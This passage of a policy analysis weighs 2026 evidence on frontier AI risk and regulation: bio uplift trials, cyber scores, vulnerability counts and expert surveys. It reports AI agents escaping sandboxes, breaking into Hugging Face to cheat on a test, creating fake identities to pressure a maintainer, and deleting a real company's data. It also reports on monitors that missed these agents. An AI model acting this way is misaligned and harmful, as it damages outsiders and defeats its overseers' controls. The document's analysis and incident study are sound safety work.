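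The two trials are consistent, because a written answer is only the start of laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write biology test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues' results support this explanation. On many of their tests, the models did better alone than novices did with the models' help, so the novices weren't getting all they could from the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph to them.

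Neither written tests nor laboratory trials are clearly the better guide to an attack. The laboratory trial provided a fully equipped workplace and a list of materials, which a real attacker would have to arrange, so it may overstate how far a novice could get. But a determined attacker could take much longer than the trial's eight weeks, practise with the models and use better software, so the trial may also understate how much a model can help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

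### How quickly the results go out of date

Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then developers had already replaced the models used in the trial.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the trial participants' notebooks and conversations, found that the models' mistakes mattered. In one of the core tasks, participants had to make some choices on a computer before they began the physical work. By the original count, 56 people with models had chosen correctly but only 12 of them (about 21%) succeeded, which suggested a lack of hands-on skill. The new analysis found that only 29 of the 56 had used a combination that could work, and that the others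 had often been badly advised by the model. Of those 29, 41% succeeded.

They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is good evidence that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, but it doesn't show how much more. The 29 may have been more able or careful than the others, so correct advice might not have given everyone a 41% chance. The task was also only one of several, and many people who made the right choices still failed at it.

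The reanalysis does weaken the argument that tacit knowledge will keep novices out however much information models provide. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) makes a broader case against it, arguing that people who speak of a single barrier confuse basic laboratory techniques, which a beginner can learn within weeks, with the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. It cites the thousands of secondary school students who learn laboratory skills for an annual biology competition. Those students have teachers, however, and most participants in the Active Site trial failed at the harder tasks even with unlimited attempts. The paper also claims that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Sceptics would dispute this claim most, and researchers can hardly demonstrate it in public.

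Later tests mostly show models improving at written and digital work. The leading agents now match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench*, and in one demonstration an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. In a trial that Anthropic published in 2026, biologists with doctorates planned dangerous biological work. They scored 0.64 on average with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. The improvement matters because experts need less help than novices to become dangerous, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts.

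There are also recent null results, including a small plan-writing trial in Reflection AI's report that found no significant difference between the company's model Beam and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Such comparisons help in judging marginal risk, but a small trial can miss a real difference, and Reflection AI did no laboratory work.

Companies' ratings of their models have become somewhat firmer since 2025. In mid-2026 Anthropic said it treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons, but not with new kinds. This rating is still a cautious working assumption, not an observation of anyone making a weapon.

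### Objections to the tests and the testers

Some critics object that companies test their own products. Ho and Berg point out that a developer has a reason to test too little or report too little, since a worrying result means extra safeguards and delay. Others suspect the opposite bias, because a company that warns its model is dangerously capable is also advertising the model's abilities. Outsiders can't easily tell which bias is stronger. Anthropic did not publish its marking scheme, and Ho and Berg could not make sense of one of its thresholds, a fivefold uplift over a baseline of 25%, because that would require a score of 125%, which no model could reach if the maximum was 100%.

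Some secrecy is reasonable when a marking scheme could also serve as a guide for attackers, but Ho and Berg found that harmless details were missing too. Independent testing is better than trust, and the best study so far is largely independent. Active Site received money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the funders had no authority over the trial. The result also surprised most experts, which is some evidence that nobody had arranged it.

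Most companies publish less than Anthropic does. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, credited only Anthropic among seven developers with an uplift trial of this kind, though OpenAI had run its GPT-4 study the year before. Ho and Berg found no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Critics are right to complain about poor evidence, but developers that publish no tests deserve the complaint more than those that publish imperfect trials.

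The comparison groups are often weak too. Anthropic's ratio of 2.53 depends heavily on how well 8 to 10 people did without a model. If that group's true average was 38%, the top of the reported range, and the average with a model was 63%, the ratio would be 1.7. If the group without a model averaged 12% instead, the ratio would be above 5. By Anthropic's own standard, a ratio of 1.7 would be comfortably acceptable, while one above 5 would count as a significant additional risk. Larger groups would fix this problem, but paid volunteers with no real interest in the task might still give up sooner than an attacker would.

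Zhang and colleagues' comparison with experts has a different weakness, since the experts worked to a short time limit while the novices had ample time. The comparison between novices with and without models is fairer and should carry more weight. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because many of the questions were ordinary science that no filter should block, and the participants were not trying to build anything.

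Finally, Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a model that does so might hold back and score too low. This would make null results less reassuring, but it would not cast doubt on high scores. It probably explains little of the Active Site result, since Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures to the kinds of mistakes that weaker models commonly make.

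### What a regulator could ask for

No kind of test is fast, realistic and cheap all at once. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which is not much for a frontier developer, but the trial took a team of four more than a year. A co-author of the trial proposes in METR's article that researchers run large trials about twice a year and use them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. He also thinks companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good filters take months to develop.

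This schedule suits hosted models, since a developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result. The article acknowledges that it doesn't work for releases that nobody can reverse, which include open-weight models. If a regulator insisted on a positive laboratory trial before imposing any duty, copies of the model might be widely distributed by the time the trial ended. But a regulator who treated a high score on a question set as proof of danger would have restricted the models of 2025 because of an effect that the best laboratory trial later failed to find.

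The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters who had predicted the trial's outcome thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift. The risk would rise by less than the uplift because skill is only one of the things needed to cause an outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, so better evidence did narrow their disagreement, even though the trial was inconclusive.

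## The evidence from cyberattacks and from models acting outside their limits

Researchers can compare AI models' scores on hacking tests with real cyberattacks, because attacks happen every day and defenders record many of them. Biology tests allow no such comparison, since there is no known epidemic that AI helped to cause. During some hacking tests in 2026, models carried out real attacks on computers that had nothing to do with the exercise.

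### Scores in cyber tests

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data, the flag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets such tasks at several levels of difficulty. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the institute's findings. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at them 73% of the time.

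AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

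In May, AISI raised the success rate to 6 in 10, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. Claude Mythos had also become the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck, since there were only ten attempts each time, but no earlier model had finished The Last Ones.

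OpenAI uses a benchmark called ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws on their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before July its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so they had solved the other 700 at least once. Counting a task as solved after one success is a generous way to score a model, but it is relevant to security because attackers can also try many times and need to succeed only once.

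A model that takes over a simulated company might still fail against a real one whose staff notice the attack and respond. We can tell whether the scores apply outside a test only by looking at what attackers and models have actually done.

### Misuse by criminals and spies

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people making a few key decisions. Only a small number of the break-ins succeeded, and some of the findings Claude reported were false. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for them to verify its account.

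Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports on a broader look at attackers by Google's threat researchers in September 2026. They found that hackers are getting better at using AI to study software fixes and then attack organisations that have not installed them. The researchers said the increase in exploitation came from fast attacks on serious flaws, not from a large number of previously unknown ones, but they did not say that AI explained the whole increase.

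This contradicts the view that AI-assisted attacks are hypothetical. But exploiting a flaw someone has already found and described probably takes less ability than discovering a new one, so weaker models may be good enough for it. If so, a rule that covers only frontier models would do little about the kind of misuse Google sees most.

### A hundred thousand flaws

Each publicly reported software flaw gets an entry, called a CVE, in a shared catalogue. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664 by the next morning, against 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Anthropic's search programme, Glasswing, accounted for only 442 entries, so the surge comes from many researchers using many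 tools.

VulnCheck also estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, and that this share has stayed steady. Opponents of early rules can fairly say that AI has helped people find many flaws without making any given flaw likelier to be exploited. But if the share stays the same while the number of published flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At 1.4%, about 670 of the flaws published in 2025 would be exploited, and about 1,400 of those published in 2026.

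Other counts show a smaller rise. Cisco Talos, a security company's research unit, found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Exploitation has grown by every count, though probably more slowly than the discovery of flaws.

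Microsoft's figures show the same gap. The company published about 100 fixes a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October. Attackers had exploited only one of the October flaws before the fixes came out.

There are good reasons to be reassured by this. Reported flaws can be fixed, and the Talos researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. In July a VulnCheck researcher said AI was helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). If that continues, software could end up safer than before.

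But the catalogue mostly contains flaws that people chose to report. An attacker who uses a model to find a flaw has good reason to keep it secret, so it is counted only if a defender later discovers it. The figures also don't measure damage, since one exploited flaw may affect a single company or thousands. The number of reported flaws is itself a burden on security teams. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that these teams now need data on real attacks to decide what to fix first, because severity scores are no longer enough.

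The absence of an AI-driven cyber catastrophe is better evidence of safety than the absence of an AI-assisted epidemic, because many people want to hack for money and big attacks are usually discovered within months. But the most capable models have not been widely available for long, and developers have mostly kept them on their own servers. Given Epoch's estimate of how far open-weight models lag, criminals could not have downloaded a model as capable as Mythos Preview until about October or November 2026, and most of the reassuring figures come from before then.

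### The PHP scare

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

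By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

People who think the warnings about AI are exaggerated can point out that defenders used AI to find the flaws and that the predicted disaster did not follow, while people who are more worried can call the episode a near miss. The evidence doesn't really favour either reading, because nobody knows how many attacks the fixes and the restricted access prevented, and five days is a short time. It does show that large organisations can respond quickly to a threat of this kind without a law about frontier models, at least when a fix exists.

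### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not yet know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the agent had been running on OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from an internal test.

The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI had been running the ExploitGym test with reduced safeguards. The company had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. They then searched other companies' systems for the answers.

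Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

The break-in did not improve the test scores. In many cases the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly expected OpenAI's marking software to check how they had got it. Hard tasks seem to have been an important cause. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

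One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then justified the attack by the goal. Others called the attack unethical and refused to take part. OpenAI found that it had sometimes accidentally rewarded cheating during training, which may have made such misbehaviour more likely.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion with the help of its own open-source models, which supports the argument that defenders need access to capable models. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI but called the attack's autonomy "quite mind-blowing".

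OpenAI locked away the prototype's weights, paused part of its training and delayed its next model, Astra. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour independently. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

### Mythos 5 in a British government test

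UK AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, for which the institute ran a capture-the-flag challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as was normal for such tests.

AISI counted 19 actions that models took against real people or organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in a combined 44 runs.

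In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow.

AISI accepted part of the blame. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately. But Mythos 5 sometimes acted this way even when it had everything it needed.

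Anthropic then found similar cases in its own records. It disclosed three on 30 July and a fourth later, all from cyber tests built by one outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a mistake in the setup. In one case Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. At least one of these cases therefore harmed people outside the test, unlike AISI's cases.

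### Did the agents do as they were asked?

Yann LeCun told Fortune on 1 October that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents and that they were "totally preventable". *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also attributes the incidents to people, and holds management responsible.

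Much of the evidence supports them. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. When OpenAI later repeated its test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that monitors it already used elsewhere would have alerted its staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

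LeCun's description fits OpenAI's sandbox less well than the others, because it was not simply left open. The agents escaped by finding flaws nobody had known about. Better engineering could still have stopped them, but it has to improve as models get better at finding flaws.

His claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked is also only half right. They pursued the goals they were given, and Anthropic found no sign of any other goal in its four cases. But nobody had asked them to deceive a software maintainer or attack Hugging Face. Similarly, a debt collector who breaks into a house to recover money is pursuing the goal he was given, but he isn't doing exactly what he was asked.

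These incidents evidently depend on how developers train a model as well as on the sandbox. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of its runs, while all the other models together did so in about 1%. Some of those models may have been less capable, but Anthropic found a similar difference when it recreated the conditions of the incidents in simulation. In one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

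Mythos 5 may have thought that everything was part of the exercise, as it often wrote in its reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They replayed the incident with simulated responses, so the model could not reach anyone real. Before each replay, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test.

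With more of these edits, Mythos 5 was more likely to answer, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it kept attacking just as often, and with all 16 edits it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

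These results make an innocent misunderstanding less likely, but they have weaknesses. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in just three models. The replays were also simulations, so a model that treated its target as simulated was correct. Opus 5.5, the only model that did not attack, may have done better partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test of its behaviour.

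In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, which is roughly LeCun's view. But after a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It still thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

Others draw stronger conclusions. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators even wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last warning people get. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the rationalist forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly "prosaic". These writers are right that better sandboxes don't fix a model's willingness to attack. But the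 incidents involved models pursuing narrow tasks with their usual safeguards reduced, so they are much better evidence of recklessness than of ambition to escape human control.

The attack seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, though Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected one. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI said anything, a government institute reported similar behaviour, and the episode caused OpenAI delays and legal trouble.

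### Whether preventable means unregulated

LeCun calls such incidents preventable and treats that as a reason not to worry. It could also be an argument against regulation, if developers already have enough reason to prevent the incidents without it. OpenAI's own systems were among those affected, and the company didn't need a new law to respond with stronger isolation, more monitoring and clearer rules about who can stop a test.

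The British case gives critics another good argument. AISI, a government body that specialises in testing dangerous models, made a similar mistake. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A law based on the standard testing practice of 2025 might have required open access, or at least approved it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI has since stopped giving open access as standard.

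The damage was also small by the standards of frontier AI laws. None of these incidents came near the $500 million in damage that SB 1047 would have counted as a critical cyber harm, so people who want evidence of catastrophe before accepting a rule still don't have it.

Even so, the fact that an accident was preventable is usually an argument for a safety rule, since a rule can't stop an unpreventable one. Negligence law likewise faults a company for skipping an easy precaution because it could have taken it. OpenAI had effective monitors and did not run them on these tests. Axios reports that an internal team had seen agents going online without permission in May, and that when a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, the staff on call let the test continue.

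The companies' incentives are also weaker than they look, because some of the harm falls on others. Hugging Face, Modal's customer and the open-source maintainer had not agreed to take part in anyone's test. OpenAI and Anthropic both had failures of this kind, and Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing. When several leading developers make similar mistakes within months, it is hard to believe that competition alone was keeping standards high. LeCun's remark that many of them don't understand basic cybersecurity strengthens the case for outside supervision.

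Existing law covers these events only partly. Hugging Face could probably sue for negligence, and Alabama is investigating under its existing powers. But American computer crime law generally punishes people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended a break-in. Opponents of SB 1047 relied on the argument that hacking is already illegal, which is much stronger when a person has decided to hack.

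The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was also an internal one, of the kind that a rule about pre-release tests would miss. AISI drew the same lesson from its own incident, warning that harm may come from capable agents in internal research and not only from people misusing public models. A useful duty would therefore apply while a developer is still training and testing. It could require developers to monitor models under test and keep them away from outsiders' systems, but let engineers choose the technique so that the law doesn't fix a particular sandbox design. This duty would also match the principle in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

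Engineering rules like these would not fully solve the problem. When Anthropic later tested its newer live monitors on its incidents, they reliably caught the behaviour, but another type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The company's pre-release tests also had not shown that the model might behave so badly. A regulator who required only a sandbox and a monitor would be relying on both to stay effective as the models improve.

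The case for compulsory incident reports is easier to make. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while gathering records for METR's investigation. It then used software to scan about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. Without the outside review, Anthropic might never have found the January incident.

Developers have begun to report more voluntarily. In September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). METR wants all developers to log such cases and open the worst to deeper investigation, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. But voluntary arrangements depend on the company's continued goodwill.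 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

Lawyers could argue either way about whether SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents covers the Hugging Face breach, in which agents broke into another company to cheat on a test. Most of the law's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Another covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only when the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

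## How experts are divided, and why

Experts who have seen the same tests and incidents still disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. The disagreement looks larger or smaller depending heavily on who answers a survey and how the questions are worded. People also tend to quote answers about risk as though they were answers about regulation.

### How worried AI researchers are

The most quoted figure comes from an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15% of those it contacted. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

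A critic in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have leaned towards alarm. The wording of such questions matters. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of other probabilities for comparison, gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The respondents were members of the public, and AI researchers may be better with small numbers, but anyone would find it awkward to answer "one in a million" when asked for a percentage.

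In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers about their concerns without asking for probabilities. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had written recent AI papers. About 7.6% started the survey and 5.3% finished it, which left 4,260 usable responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Asked about AI as a whole, 87% thought its benefits at least matched its risks.

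The 3% figure is easy to misread. Each person named only one worry, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% could still reasonably answer "fake news". Another 4% named alignment and control, which the researchers counted separately. The most common answer, malicious use, is one of the main things frontier AI laws try to prevent, though many respondents were probably thinking of scams rather than pandemics. The answers also predate nearly all the test results and incidents of 2025 and 2026.

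A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is much more alarming. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In late 2025 the researchers took 272 experts through three rounds of questions about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts came from 37 countries (MIT Sloan, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026).

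The panel estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage, within five years if nobody took new precautions. The average estimate was above 10% for 18 of the risks, and for dangerous capabilities it was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). Five risks stayed above 10% even with practical precautions. They included weapons and cyberattacks, but also unemployment and environmental harm.

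These percentages are hard to take literally. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18). The categories overlap, so the panel's answers imply a lower figure, but people who estimate many dangers one at a time often reach an implausible total. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies.

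The two groups of respondents also differ. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to anyone who publishes on AI, including people who only apply it in other sciences. Many members of the Delphi panel study AI risk or governance professionally. These members know more about the dangers than a typical computer vision researcher does, but many presumably chose the work because they were already worried.

*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects far higher estimates from some researchers who work or have worked at the leading companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people spoke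 up because they hold strong views, so we can't tell from their estimates how common such views are.

### What researchers think about regulation

Someone can think AI's benefits outweigh its risks and still want safety laws, as most people think about cars. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found them much more optimistic than the public, but O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups wanted more regulation. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% favoured it, apparently using the same 2024 survey that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed.

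Support for slowing or stopping frontier development may have grown since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to do one or the other. But surveys differ in their respondents and questions, so this result isn't firm evidence of a trend.

The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected of AI by 2035. They disagreed widely about how capable it would be, but almost all thought governments were failing to keep up (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*).

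Few surveys ask researchers whether governments should act now or later. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) did, although only about AI systems that might have experiences of their own. About 264 AI researchers responded to each of these statements:

| Governments should... | Agree | Disagree | Neither or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ban such systems | 15% | 66% | 19% |
| pass regulation now | 41% | 40% | 19% |
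| pass regulation once such systems exist or soon will | 38% | 43% | 19% |
| never regulate them | 11% | 78% | 11% |

Researchers might answer differently about hacking or biological weapons, where there is more evidence. Still, as in the other surveys, few experts oppose regulation outright. They disagree mainly over how soon it should come and how much it should demand. None of these surveys asked about particular duties, such as publishing a safety plan or getting a licence, so they don't show whether experts would support a law like SB 53.

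### Why the two sides don't converge

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out why informed people disagree so much about the risk of extinction from AI. Some were AI experts who were worried about the risk. The others were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The two groups spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments, but neither changed its estimate much.

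The institute also asked the participants to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if it did, and the concerned group would worry less if it didn't. But the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point.

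The gap is hard to close because a sceptic would need very strong evidence to move from a 0.12% probability of catastrophe to 20%. Those probabilities are odds of about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, so the evidence would have to be about 200 times more likely to appear if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not. Single events are rarely that informative. LeCun took even the Hugging Face breach, which might seem to be such evidence, as proof of bad engineering.

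The groups were much closer about the distant future. The median probability they gave for AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics put the burden of proof on anyone predicting something unprecedented, and they expected large changes to take a long time. The concerned group thought that building something more intelligent than people was reason enough to expect trouble.

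Expectations about AI's abilities seem to explain less. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, so superforecasters now expect faster progress on this measure (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). They may not be the same superforecasters who took part in 2023, but someone can clearly expect rapid progress in software without expecting a catastrophe.

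METR (2025) found a similar problem when it worked with the institute on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters about what would follow if AI could automate AI research. Some people think this would transform the economy, while others doubt it, so better measurements of AI's research ability won't settle the argument unless people also agree on what the measurements imply.

### LeCun against Hinton and Bengio

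LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award for 2018, but they disagree in this debate. LeCun restated his position in Seoul on 12 October 2026, calling an AI takeover science fiction, as 박 (Park, 2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that today's systems mostly reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He also said that they don't understand the physical world well enough to predict what will happen next, which will take a new kind of system. He expects progress to come gradually in many fields, so he doesn't expect a superhuman AI to suddenly appear and take control.

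He had earlier compared regulating frontier models to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them. Engineers later made jets very safe through decades of small improvements, and he expects the same for AI. In Seoul he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

Many researchers have shared LeCun's doubts about current methods. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. But LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is large, because finding security flaws is software work, and so is much of AI research. A system that is very bad at physical tasks could therefore still be dangerous to a power company.

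Gradual progress doesn't guarantee much warning either. Within about a year, models went from failing all of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks to completing most of them. A researcher who follows every model may see that as gradual, but a water company that replaces its control systems every twenty years would not.

The comparison with jets also supports the case for regulating now. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, long before jet airliners existed. Congress regulated the aircraft people were already flying and did not try to regulate jets. LeCun is right that rules for imaginary machines would probably be useless, but most duties in frontier AI laws apply to models that developers are building now.

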